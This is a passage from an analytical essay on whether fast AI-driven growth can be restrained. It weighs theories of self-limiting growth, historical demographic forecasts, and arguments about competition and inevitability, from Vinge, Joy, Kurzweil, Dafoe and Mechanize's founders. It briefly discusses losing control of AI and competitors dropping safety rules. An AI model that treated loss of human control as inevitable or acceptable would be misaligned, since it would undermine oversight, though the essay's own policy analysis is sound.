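Anthropic has already written a rule of this kind. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. The company said in its share offering documents that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra, reading the policy alongside METR's report, thinks the company has already crossed it. The rule removes the need to predict a year, but people can still dispute whether the condition has been met, especially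 when the company that must act also holds the evidence. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to capability and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Whether loss is a suitable measure for such limits is a separate question, but tying them to progress in safety has an advantage over setting dates, because developers won't have stopped unnecessarily if growth is slower than expected.

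The population forecast shows why the measure should include the rate of growth. People could see from the growth rate in the mid-1970s that population was leaving its curve, but they could not see it in the total until the 1990s. For AI, the equivalent would be to track how much AI speeds up research and whether each speed-up leads to another, as well as how capable the latest model is.

Acting too early has drawbacks. A halt postpones medicines and other benefits, and rules written before anyone understands the danger may address the wrong problem. After a false alarm, people are less likely to believe the next one. Delayed progress may also return in a burst, as it would have at OpenAI if gw is right about the two years of accumulated research.

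China's population policy is a painful example of a forecast gone wrong. In the late 1970s Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, applied control theory to his country's population, much as von Foerster had suggested doing for the world. He projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. His projections helped persuade the leadership to adopt the one-child policy in 1980, and officials enforced it for decades with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. But the number of children per woman had already fallen by about half during the 1970s. Song had extrapolated from a trend that was changing as he worked, and the people harmed by his error had no part in the forecast.

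Delay does little harm until the point when its effects can't be repaired. In the earlier example with $\beta = 2$, the quantity reaches infinity in year 20. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and bring into force, governments have to begin by year 15. By then the quantity is four times its starting size, compared with 2.8 times under ordinary exponential growth with the same first doubling. The whole case for acting would rest on that difference, and sceptics could reasonably say that a one-off improvement explained it. By year 17.5 the quantity would be eight times its starting size and the argument would be much easier to win, but there would be too little time left to negotiate the treaty and bring it into force.

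Governments can start preparing before the evidence is clear. They can train inspectors, pass laws that take effect only when a threshold is crossed, and negotiate in advance what each country would do. They lose little by this if the danger turns out to be distant, and it shortens the five years needed to respond. Responding faster helps as much as getting an earlier warning, and is easier to achieve.

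Actually restraining growth requires comparing risks. If a year's delay means losing one year of benefits, and permanent loss of control would mean losing the equivalent of two hundred, the delay is worth it when it lowers the chance of losing control by more than half a percentage point. The answer depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk, not on a date. That reduction depends on whether people use the time well and whether their rivals also wait. Someone who accepts Thorstad's case will put the possible reduction near zero, while Lifland and his colleagues would put it far above half a point.

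## Whether growth restrains itself

If growth slowed on its own, nobody would have to work out what a delay is worth. There are two theories of how this might happen. According to the first, a civilisation acquires self-control along with dangerous tools, since any that didn't would already have destroyed itself. According to the second, fast growth creates problems faster than anyone can solve them, and so ends. If either is right, steering would be unnecessary, though under the second, growth might end through collapse.

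### The law of techno-humanitarian balance

The Russian psychologist Akop Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, sets out what he calls the law of techno-humanitarian balance. The more powerful a society's tools and weapons are, the better it must restrain its own behaviour in order to survive. He writes this as a ratio:

$$S_i = \frac{f_1(R)}{f_2(T)}$$

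Here $S_i$ is internal sustainability, a society's ability to avoid disasters of its own making. $R$ is the quality of cultural regulation, meaning the morals, customs and laws that restrain people, and $T$ is the power of technology. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ put $R$ and $T$ on a common scale. If weapons improve while morals and laws stay the same, $S_i$ falls. Technology also helps a society withstand droughts, earthquakes and invaders, so an advanced society has less to fear from nature and more from its own leaders and crowds.

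Nazaretyan starts from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's observation that animals with deadly natural weapons have strong instincts against using them on their own kind. Early humans had weak teeth and correspondingly weak inhibitions when they learned to make stone choppers. Nazaretyan thinks that many groups wiped themselves out, and that those that survived had acquired an artificial restraint, beginning with the fear that the dead would take revenge.

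He finds the same sequence later in history. Iron weapons were cheaper and lighter than bronze ones, so rulers could arm the whole male population, and wars became so bloody that they threatened the most advanced states. Within a few centuries, the Hebrew prophets, Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates appeared, along with ideas of conscience and of the enemy as a fellow human being. In the seventeenth century, artillery and firearms devastated central Europe during the Thirty Years' War. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war, spared Europe most religious wars for the next two and a half centuries.

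Nazaretyan's statistical evidence in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* (2009) is the bloodshed ratio, the number of killings in a century divided by the population. Killings include deaths from war, political repression and everyday violence, and the population is the sum of the numbers alive at the beginning, middle and end of the century. By his estimate, wars killed 100 to 120 million people in the twentieth century, or about 1% of the summed population of 10.1 billion. He gets roughly the same percentage for the nineteenth century and a higher one for the fourteenth to the seventeenth. Between 2000 and 2010, all forms of violence killed about half a million people a year, or roughly 7 in every 100,000. Weapons became about a million times more powerful in the hundred years before 1950, so he concludes that culture must have compensated.

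These figures are too rough to support a law. In 2009 Nazaretyan put the world's war deaths in the nineteenth century at 35 million, but in 2017 he cited Chinese historians who attribute 60 to 100 million deaths to the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion alone. Their figures would raise the century's ratio for war from about 1% to 2% or 3%, and turn a level trend into a steep fall. The denominator is also odd, because more than half of the 10.1 billion are people who were alive in 2000, whereas most of the war deaths came before 1950. Fast population growth after a war therefore makes the war look less deadly.

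The average can also fall while the risk of something much worse grows. Suppose nuclear weapons create a 1% chance each year of a war that kills half of humanity. The odds of getting through 69 years without such a war would be about even, and the bloodshed ratio could keep improving throughout that time.

### What selection can and cannot produce

Even if the figures were sound, the law would only describe what a society needs to survive, without assuring that the society will get it. Nazaretyan himself writes that past societies succumbed to such crises more often than they solved them. His account of how a crisis develops makes natural restraint look even less likely. New power brings easy successes, which make people feel omnipotent and want "small victorious wars", and strong emotion makes their thinking cruder. So $R$ tends to fall just when a rising $T$ requires more of it.

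The law can predict whether a society will survive only if $R$ can be measured before the outcome is known. In 2009 Nazaretyan admitted that he had not settled how to measure $R$ or what the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ were, and that the law's universality was still hypothetical. He proposed building $R$ from the complexity of a society's organisation, its culture and its members' thinking, none of which is restraint. Without an independent measure, a society's regulation can be judged only by whether the society survived. One of his examples is a mountain Khmer tribe that obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. The hunters killed off the game and then shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. The tribe would have fitted the law equally well if it had flourished.

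Selection can still produce restraint under the right conditions. There must be many separate societies, their failures must stay local, and others must inherit or copy what the survivors did. Suppose each society has a 20% chance of adapting to a dangerous new weapon. With ten isolated societies, the chance that at least one adapts is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, and its customs can then spread. With a single society covering the planet, the chance is 20% and there is no second attempt. The past that Nazaretyan describes resembles the first case much more than the present does. (Among rival states, selection may even favour the least restrained, a problem that belongs to the question of competition.)

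Nazaretyan responds by supposing that selection acts on whole planetary civilisations, and that perhaps only one of them will develop enough self-control to spread into the cosmos. This gives the inhabitants of any particular planet no reason to be confident of their own survival. He once put humanity's chance of surviving the twenty-first century at about even, as the astronomer Martin Rees did, but by 2017 he thought that too optimistic. He suspected that people may need an enemy to feel solidarity, which would limit how much self-control they can develop, while technology may have no such limit.

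### Cities and the shrinking interval

The theory that growth exhausts itself has more mathematics behind it, drawn from the study of cities. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) compared cities of different sizes in the United States, China and Europe and found that many quantities $Y$ follow a power law, $Y = Y_0N^{\beta}$, where $N$ is a city's population. For the number of petrol stations in American cities, $\beta$ was 0.77, so a city twice as large has about 15% fewer stations per person. For housing it was 1.00. For new patents it was 1.27, so doubling the population goes with about 21% more patents per person. Wages, serious crime and new AIDS cases also had exponents above 1. The paper attributes these higher exponents to social contact, which multiplies as a city grows.

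They then derived an equation for a city's growth. Suppose the city obtains resources $Y_0N^{\beta}$ per unit of time. Keeping each resident costs $R$ (no longer Nazaretyan's $R$), and adding a new one costs $E$. Whatever is left over after maintenance pays for new people:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}N^{\beta} - \frac{R}{E}N$$

This is the general growth equation with the resources used for maintenance subtracted. If $\beta$ is below 1, maintenance eventually takes all the resources and the population levels off. If $\beta$ is above 1 and the city has more resources than maintenance requires, the population reaches a finite-time singularity, as before. When maintenance takes only a small share of the resources, the time left before the singularity is roughly proportional to $1/N^{\beta-1}$.

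A real city would run out of resources first and collapse. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that cities avoid this through major innovations, which restart the equation under new conditions. But each restart begins with a larger population, so the next innovation is needed after a shorter interval. A tenfold larger population cuts the interval to $10^{-0.2}$, or about 63%, of its former length if $\beta$ is 1.2, and to $10^{-1.2}$, or about 6%, if $\beta$ is 2.2. Both cases in the table start with an interval of 50 years.

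| Population at restart | Time to next deadline, $\beta = 1.2$ | Time to next deadline, $\beta = 2.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 50 years |
| 10 | 32 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 20 years | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 13 years | 5 days |

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply this to entire planets. They conjecture that the internet is turning the world into one virtual city, with an exponent above 1 like that of an ordinary city. Eventually the interval between deadlines becomes shorter than the time the civilisation needs to innovate, so it misses a deadline and either collapses or falls back to a lower level of activity. They call this asymptotic burnout. They also think the exponent might rise, perhaps above 2, if machines came to do most of the communicating.

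Wong and Bartlett write that when $\beta$ is below 2 the intervals add up to infinity, so a civilisation that met every deadline could last forever, and that above 2 the total is finite. This holds only if each cycle adds about the same number of people. If each cycle multiplies the population by ten, as in the table, the total is finite for both exponents, at about 135 years when $\beta$ is 1.2 and 53 years when it is 2.2. On that assumption, a civilisation has a final date even at the exponent of ordinary cities, and machines would only bring it closer.

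There are better reasons to doubt that any such date exists. The exponents come from comparing different cities at one time, but the growth equation describes one city over many years. In *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) calculated exponents both ways for 275 Chinese cities between 2000 and 2016. For economic output, the exponent across cities averaged 1.14, but the exponents for individual cities over time averaged 3.18. China's economy was growing quickly whether or not a given city gained people, which would explain some of the gap. For built-up land, the exponents for individual cities ranged from −6 to 13. An exponent of 1.2 from a comparison across cities is therefore weak evidence of how a single city, or the planet, will develop.

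The equation also implies that larger cities should always grow proportionally faster than small ones when $\beta$ is above 1. In *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026), including Dirk Helbing, a co-author of the 2007 study, checked this in 99 countries from 1975 to 2025. In the less urbanised countries, cities of more than a million people did grow about 7% faster than the national average. In the more urbanised countries they grew no faster than average. The study does not establish the cause, but suggests several possibilities, including congestion, housing costs and a dwindling supply of migrants from the countryside. So urban growth does seem to lose its feedback gently as a country matures, without burnout. A planet as a whole also has no outside countryside to draw migrants from.

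Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that their hypothesis depends on several large assumptions and has no evidence yet. Its most useful part is the comparison between how fast problems arrive and how fast people can respond, which matters even if the formula for the interval is wrong.

### Who would do the awakening

Wong and Bartlett think a civilisation can avoid burnout through a "homeostatic awakening", in which it sees where it is heading and puts stability and well-being ahead of growth. They measure time from the beginning of the dataome, their term for the information that people keep outside their heads, in writing, buildings and computers. Let $t_{\text{awakening}}$ be the time at which the civilisation understands its trajectory, and $t_{\text{burnout}}$ the time at which it collapses. The window for action is

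$$\Delta t_{\text{window}} = t_{\text{burnout}} - t_{\text{awakening}}$$

Nothing guarantees that a civilisation will awaken before it burns out. Burnout depends on how quickly problems and solutions arrive, while awakening depends on when someone develops the science to detect the problem. Wong and Bartlett point out that ant colonies and Stone Age bands did not produce such science. On Earth it came from cities, whose growth was the danger in the first place, so the understanding may arrive late or not at all. They believe that humanity has a window between awakening and burnout, because they count the 2007 study of cities as part of its awakening.

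The window between awakening and burnout also has to be long enough. Wong and Bartlett expect a civilisation to survive if it discovers how to change course within that window. If people understood the danger in 2007 and burnout was due in 2057, a remedy discovered in 2067 would come too late. This test is too generous, because it allows no time for people to agree on the remedy and make everyone follow it.

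Wong and Bartlett also leave unclear who awakens. They write that "a civilization" understands its path and "humanity" recognises its mistake, but a paper about cities could persuade some scientists without changing the minds of humanity as a whole. Their historical "mini-awakenings" are more specific, and in each one particular people decided and others had to comply. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the nuclear powers cut their arsenals from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000, and an international commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Wong and Bartlett's example of a whole society choosing another path is Bhutan, whose government pursues "Gross National Happiness", but they concede that it may be an isolated case.

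They also find hope in the way healthy cells can sometimes bring a cancerous neighbour back to normal. But unlike countries and companies, those cells share their genes and evolved to cooperate over hundreds of millions of years. A homeostatic awakening is therefore a form of steering, and the theory assumes that someone will manage it.

Wong and Bartlett mention one way growth might end without anyone deciding to end it. People could become so absorbed in virtual worlds that civilisation turns inward and serves "the dataome's priorities". Such a civilisation might well be stable, but if people no longer set the direction of change, it would also be a post-singularity regime.

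### What the silence of the galaxy can show

If civilisations usually restrain their growth or burn out, we might see evidence of it in the sky. Estimates of how long a civilisation would take to spread across the galaxy run from 1 to 100 million years, and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old. If even one had expanded steadily, it should have reached us long ago. Yet nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

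Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, reply that this reasoning assumes fast growth. Perhaps no intelligent species can sustain exponential growth. Fast-growing civilisations would then have collapsed or slowed down, and slow-growing ones would not have reached us yet. The silence would rule out only civilisations that kept growing fast. They give human examples of both slow growth and collapse. The !Kung San of the Kalahari are as intelligent as anyone else and did not expand exponentially. The people of Easter Island may have exhausted their resources and declined sharply in number.

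Exponential growth certainly has to end. Human energy use has been rising by about 2% a year, and at that rate it would equal the entire output of the Sun in roughly 1,500 years. But a civilisation could fill the galaxy while growing far more slowly. Going from one star to the galaxy's roughly 100 billion takes about 37 doublings, so a civilisation that doubled the number of stars it occupied every 27 million years would fill the galaxy in a billion years. Growth that slow would count as sustainable by any earthly standard. Limits on growth can therefore explain why we have detected no other civilisations only if every civilisation stops expanding almost completely. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) similarly objects that a limit that stops only some civilisations before they begin to settle other stars leaves the paradox unresolved.

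Haqq-Misra and Baum claim only that the silence makes it more likely that humanity must slow its growth to survive. They give three reasons why it does not prove this. An asteroid could destroy a civilisation whatever its rate of growth. The limit to growth might also lie beyond a single planet, in which case growth would be safe until a species had settled its solar system. And sustained rapid growth may be possible even if no civilisation has yet achieved it.

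Seeing no other civilisations makes it more likely that fast growth always fails, but how much more likely depends on how surprising this is. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that fast growth always fails, and a 50% chance of seeing no other civilisations if it doesn't. Seeing none raises the 20% to 33%. But if intelligent life is so rare that there was a 95% chance of seeing none even if fast growth can succeed, the 20% rises only to 21%. Nobody knows how rare intelligent life is, so we can't tell which calculation is closer.

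The bigger difficulty for the question of steering is that a civilisation that restrained itself, one that collapsed and one that never existed are all silent, so we can't tell them apart. Wong and Bartlett accept this, and write that the proportion of civilisations that awaken makes no difference to what astronomers would see. The silence is also weak evidence against intelligence explosions that led to machines spreading through the galaxy. But we can't tell from it whether such explosions are impossible, whether the machines never spread, or whether there was nobody to start one.

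### How population growth bent

The human population is one large quantity whose growth was once faster than exponential and then slowed without a catastrophe. According to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?*, women had almost five children each on average in 1950 and have 2.2 now. The replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the last, is about 2.1. Two-thirds of people live in countries below it, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*.

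World fertility may now have fallen below the replacement rate. In a paper described by Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak in 2056, three decades before the United Nations expects it to. They warn against naming an exact year for the fall below replacement, because the estimates differ by a few hundredths of a child and the margin of error may be larger (*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*).

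Birth rates are also a direct test of the city equation, in which every surplus produces more people. The richest societies mostly have few children, which in the equation means that $E$, the resources needed to add a person, rose along with income. If $E$ grows in proportion to $N^{\beta-1}$, the feedback and the finite-time singularity both disappear.

The causes demographers usually cite for falling birth rates are mostly unplanned. When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to have the family they want. Girls who stay at school marry later and can earn more, so they give up more income if they stay at home to raise children. In a city, children cost more to house and educate and do less useful work than on a farm. Modern contraception made it easier for couples to have fewer children, but it can't have been essential, since births in France began to fall in the eighteenth century,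 before it existed.

Governments also tried to bring births down. Iran promoted family planning vigorously from 1989, while Brazil never ran a national campaign to limit births, yet their rates are now almost the same, at 1.49 and 1.5 children per woman, according to bne IntelliNews' *The baby bust*. Chile's is lower still, at 1.14. Since countries with such different policies and religions have ended up with similarly low birth rates, policy is unlikely to have been the main cause.

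An experiment in Bangladesh gives a better measure of what policy can do. From 1977, health workers in the district of Matlab visited women at home with contraceptives and advice in about half of 141 villages. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that the programme lowered fertility by about 15% compared with the other villages, though births fell a long way there too. The effect of policy is harder to judge in China, where births fell before the one-child policy, but partly because the government was already pressing couples to marry late and have fewer children. Overall, policy seems to have hastened a decline that would mostly have happened anyway.

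Governments' attempts to raise births again also suggest that they did not control the fall, because if they had, they should have found it easier to reverse. Many governments now pay people to have children, but Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) finds that this raises fertility slightly at best. Once a country's fertility rate has dropped to 1.5 children per woman or less, it has stayed low.

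So growth can slow without a regulator, but the reason population growth slowed is not encouraging for AI. Parents bear most of the burden of raising another child, so couples who wanted a better life for themselves had fewer children. Nobody had to give up an advantage for the common good. With AI, a company that builds a stronger model collects the profit, while most of the danger falls on other people. Companies therefore have an incentive to speed up growth, at least until customers, insurers or courts make them pay for the risk.

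The slowdown was also gradual, and it affected only population. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, but even on the earlier estimate, the population itself will not peak until about ninety years after that. Meanwhile, energy use and technical power kept rising. A smaller generation can still build more capable machines, and a shortage of workers may give employers another reason to want them.

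### Chaisson's case that machines cannot be stopped

In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) takes the opposite view, that the growth of machines is part of nature and won't restrain itself. He measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. Human society has gone from about 4 watts per kilogram among hunter-gatherers to about 50 today. A laptop uses nearly 30, an airliner about 1,000 and a military jet about 10,000. Stars and galaxies use at most a hundredth of a watt per kilogram. Chaisson plots these values against time and gets a curve that rises over 14 billion years.

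In Chaisson's view, a technological singularity would be one more step in a series that includes the first stars, the first cells and the first language. He expects people and machines to coexist, as plants and animals do, and perhaps to become more alike. He says we "should not, indeed could not" halt the growth of machines.

Neither half of that answer follows from Chaisson's curve. A natural process can still be worth preventing, as plague is. The curve does not support "could not" because it connects the most complex systems of each era and leaves out the many that failed. Chaisson writes that evolution has few winners and mostly losers. Complexity might keep rising somewhere in the universe while it levels off on Earth. He also holds that evolutionary events are unpredictable even in principle, which is hard to reconcile with certainty about this one. Energy per gram is a poor guide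 to the danger of a singularity, because it ranks a fighter jet far above the human brain and, as Chaisson says, does not measure intelligence.

Some of his own evidence also supports limits. He finds that energy rate density often follows an S-curve, and that engines, aircraft and perhaps society as a whole already seem to be levelling off. He also calculates a ceiling on energy use. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and releasing heat equal to 4% of the solar energy the Earth absorbs would warm the surface by about 3°C. That ceiling is about 4,800 terawatts, eight doublings above the roughly 19 terawatts civilisation uses now. At 2% growth a year, energy use would reach it in 280 years, and the warming would occur even with no greenhouse gases.

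This limit is real, but it comes far too late to prevent an intelligence explosion in the next few decades. Chaisson recommends avoiding it by switching to sunlight and wind, which add no extra heat because the Earth absorbs that energy anyway. He therefore assumes that people can look centuries ahead and deliberately change the direction of growth.

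## Whether competition makes restraint impossible

Rivalry might prevent people from halting the growth of machines, even though nothing in Chaisson's curve rules out a halt. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

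Vinge expected competition to defeat safety rules as well. Engineers might build rules into a superhuman machine's mind, but rules strict enough to make it safe would make it less capable than a machine without them. Competitors would choose the more capable machine.

Vinge's argument works best against a law in a single country. The more of the world a law covers, the fewer people remain outside it to build the machine first. If every government enforced it, only a group working in secret could build the machine, and its chances would depend on how much equipment the work needed. Vinge also assumes that building the machine first is an advantage. A government that is terrified of such a machine presumably expects its own citizens to be harmed too, so its main reason to build one would be that it expected others to do so anyway.

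### Relinquishment and its critics

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* magazine for the kind of restraint that Vinge thought futile. He worried that the products of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) might copy themselves. An engineered germ, unlike a bomb, could keep spreading after its release. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large government laboratories, whereas the newer technologies might require little more than knowledge, and companies were developing them for profit. Joy did not believe anyone could build defences in time. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them.

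Joy knew this would be hard to enforce. Military work in these fields looks much like commercial work, so inspectors would have to enter ordinary businesses and see their trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it, even at great personal sacrifice.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his remedy of giving up whole fields of research. He argued that the laboratory methods that might produce a plague might also cure cancer, and that nanotechnology came from a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. Giving up whole fields would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", and research would continue underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish,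 the Future*, a reply by the philosopher Max More, adds that states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He thought that using enough force to stop everyone would create a dystopia.

MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) rejects relinquishment, arguing that human logic cannot anticipate what a technology will do. This is a poor argument for carrying on, because people who can't foresee a technology's effects can't be confident that it is safe either.

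Kurzweil was closer to Joy than he first appears, since he supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which tiny machines would have to fetch their copying instructions from a central server, which could refuse. Such rules would leave most of the commercial value of nanotechnology intact, so competitors would have little reason to break them. A similar rule is harder to find for AI, because the ability to do AI research, which drives an intelligence explosion, is also one of the most valuable abilities a developer can sell or use.

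Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as a hopeful precedent. Defences had kept up with them, and he put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. He expected people to respond even more vigorously to something lethal. But programmers learned to stop viruses from many small attacks, and people may not get the same chance to learn if a threat's first outbreak is a catastrophe.

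### How competition selects technologies

In 2009, Nick Bostrom stated the idea of inevitability more carefully, as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns broad capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular aircraft designs. It sets no date. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody develops a certain capability, it will almost certainly exist within 500 years, but there is a 90% chance that it won't exist in ten. Bostrom recommended trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones.

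The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism in 2015 that could make such a conjecture true. Most historians of technology had by then rejected technological determinism, because when they studied an invention closely they found people arguing, making choices and running into dead ends, and no impersonal force. Dafoe thought they were right about the details but had missed a pattern visible only at a larger scale. In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared them to scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make ripples, and so dismiss the claim that the Moon moves the sea.

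Dafoe calls his mechanism military–economic adaptationism. It has four steps:

1. A community can choose its own way of life, including which technologies it uses.
2. To keep that way of life going, it needs resources, and other communities want them too.
3. Some community adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger.
4. The others must then adopt the technology as well or lose resources to the community that has it.

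Critics of determinism have long said that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Defeats can be rare because leaders anticipate them and act to avoid them, so fear of falling behind can shape decisions even during long periods of peace.

One of Dafoe's examples is British electricity. Britain kept many small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, until war made their inefficiency too expensive and it moved to a national grid. His main case is Japan, which largely gave up firearms for about two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853.

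The mechanism also suggests when restraint can last. The sea protected Japan, while a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom to hold back. Dafoe thinks military competition has weakened in modern times, though it still has force in domestic politics. Milner and Solstad found in *Technological Change and the International System* that over the past two centuries, states adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Competition therefore varies in strength, and people can change some of the conditions that determine it.

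How long a country can refuse a technology also depends on how large an advantage it gives up. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one refuses a new technology and grows by 2% a year. If the technology raises the other's growth to 3%, the other will be about 10% larger after ten years, a gap the first could live with for generations. If growth rises to 30%, the other will be about eleven times as large. People who expect AI to transform the world expect something closer to the larger figure. A bigger predicted change gives them a stronger reason to want restraint, but it also puts more pressure on countries to abandon it.

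### The stream and the valley

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, defend an extreme version of this argument. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor. They reject the popular image of humanity as a ship's captain who can choose a course, and argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose.

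Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of extracting aluminium with electricity. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical device the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

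Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than ten thousand years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, monumental buildings, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. They compare this to octopuses and vertebrates, which separately evolved similar camera-like eyes, and conclude that many problems have only one efficient solution.

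Barnett and colleagues think the technologies that people seem to have held back were easy to do without. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism, smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Thirty years without human cloning are weak evidence of an exception, because cloning would take decades or centuries to bring any competitive advantage.

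Barnett and colleagues think nobody can prevent AI that could do any job, because it would quickly bring an enormous advantage. They also don't expect people to settle for tools that assist workers. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. In their view, the only choice left is whether to hasten full automation, and they favour hastening it for the sake of cures, longer lives and material abundance.

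### Eventually, soon, and in one form

The essay combines the claims that a technology will come eventually, that it will come soon, and that its form is fixed. These claims need different evidence and matter differently to anyone trying to steer. If AI beyond human control is certain within a thousand years but not within fifty, people have fifty years to learn how to control it.

Simultaneous invention shows mainly that inventors are replaceable. If Hall had given up in 1886, Héroult would still have given the world cheap aluminium. But both men had learned the same chemistry and had access to the same sources of electricity, so their simultaneous discovery doesn't show what would have happened if their governments had restricted the chemistry or the electricity. Likewise, an AI researcher who resigns may change little, but a limit on compute for every company would also affect everyone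 who might have replaced them.

Comparing isolated societies supports the claim that important technologies come eventually, but counts against the claim that they come soon. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. Drago's *Technocalvinism* adds cases of people who had a technology but did little with it or lost it. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until the fourteenth century AD.

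Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations share, but Drago points out that the Aztecs used it only on toys. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago doubts this because people can push wheelbarrows and the Incas used their llamas only to carry packs. The example is awkward for Barnett and colleagues either way, because either the Aztecs went without a useful technology for centuries, or wheeled transport wouldn't have been useful to them and a society's needs depend on its circumstances as well as its stage of development.

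Drago's most serious charge is that nobody could prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. If people develop a technology, that confirms the theory, and if they don't, the theory's defenders can say the technology's advantage was not decisive. The charge is fair as long as people judge the size of the advantage only after seeing the outcome. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by saying in advance how quick and how large an advantage must be to make restraint impossible, but they do not.

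They also seem not to notice that, on their own account, the date of full automation isn't fixed. If engineers at Mechanize can hasten it, other people can presumably delay it.

The claim that a technology's form is fixed has more exceptions. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power once cost much more than coal, but governments subsidised them, manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and they now compete on price. Barnett and colleagues say that people can give up an energy source because it has substitutes, and Drago replies that people had to create those substitutes. He wants people to build AI systems that likewise offer an alternative, by making workers more productive without replacing them. As automation spreads, he expects a huge market for such systems among people who want to stay employable.

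Dafoe is less hopeful about redirecting technology in this way. Someone has to identify two workable paths, at least one of which others are neglecting, and foresee where each would lead. Investors would pay well just to know about the neglected path, so that knowledge is unlikely to go unused. Drago's case has also weakened since he wrote, because it relied partly on the clumsiness of the AI agents of 2025. Both sides have a commercial interest here, and Drago's comes from having co-founded a company that builds AI to assist individuals.

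A handful of people can also change history. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false, and so may have prevented a nuclear war. If one person's judgement can matter that much, the course of civilisation is less settled than Barnett and colleagues suppose. But Petrov's decision concerned the use of a weapon that already existed, so it isn't evidence that people could have avoided inventing it. And if history is that sensitive to small events, a deliberate attempt to steer it may be as likely to go wrong as to go right.

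Social conditions affect what an invention does. Chinese printers had movable type some four centuries before Gutenberg, but their writing needed thousands of characters, so the technique transformed Europe first. In *Human agency at stake*, the pseudonymous writer senyakk replies that printing eventually spread everywhere, and that digital type now handles Chinese easily. Senyakk therefore accepts that automation is inevitable but thinks people can still decide how fast it comes, where they use it and who benefits, as long as a few owners do not decide for everyone.

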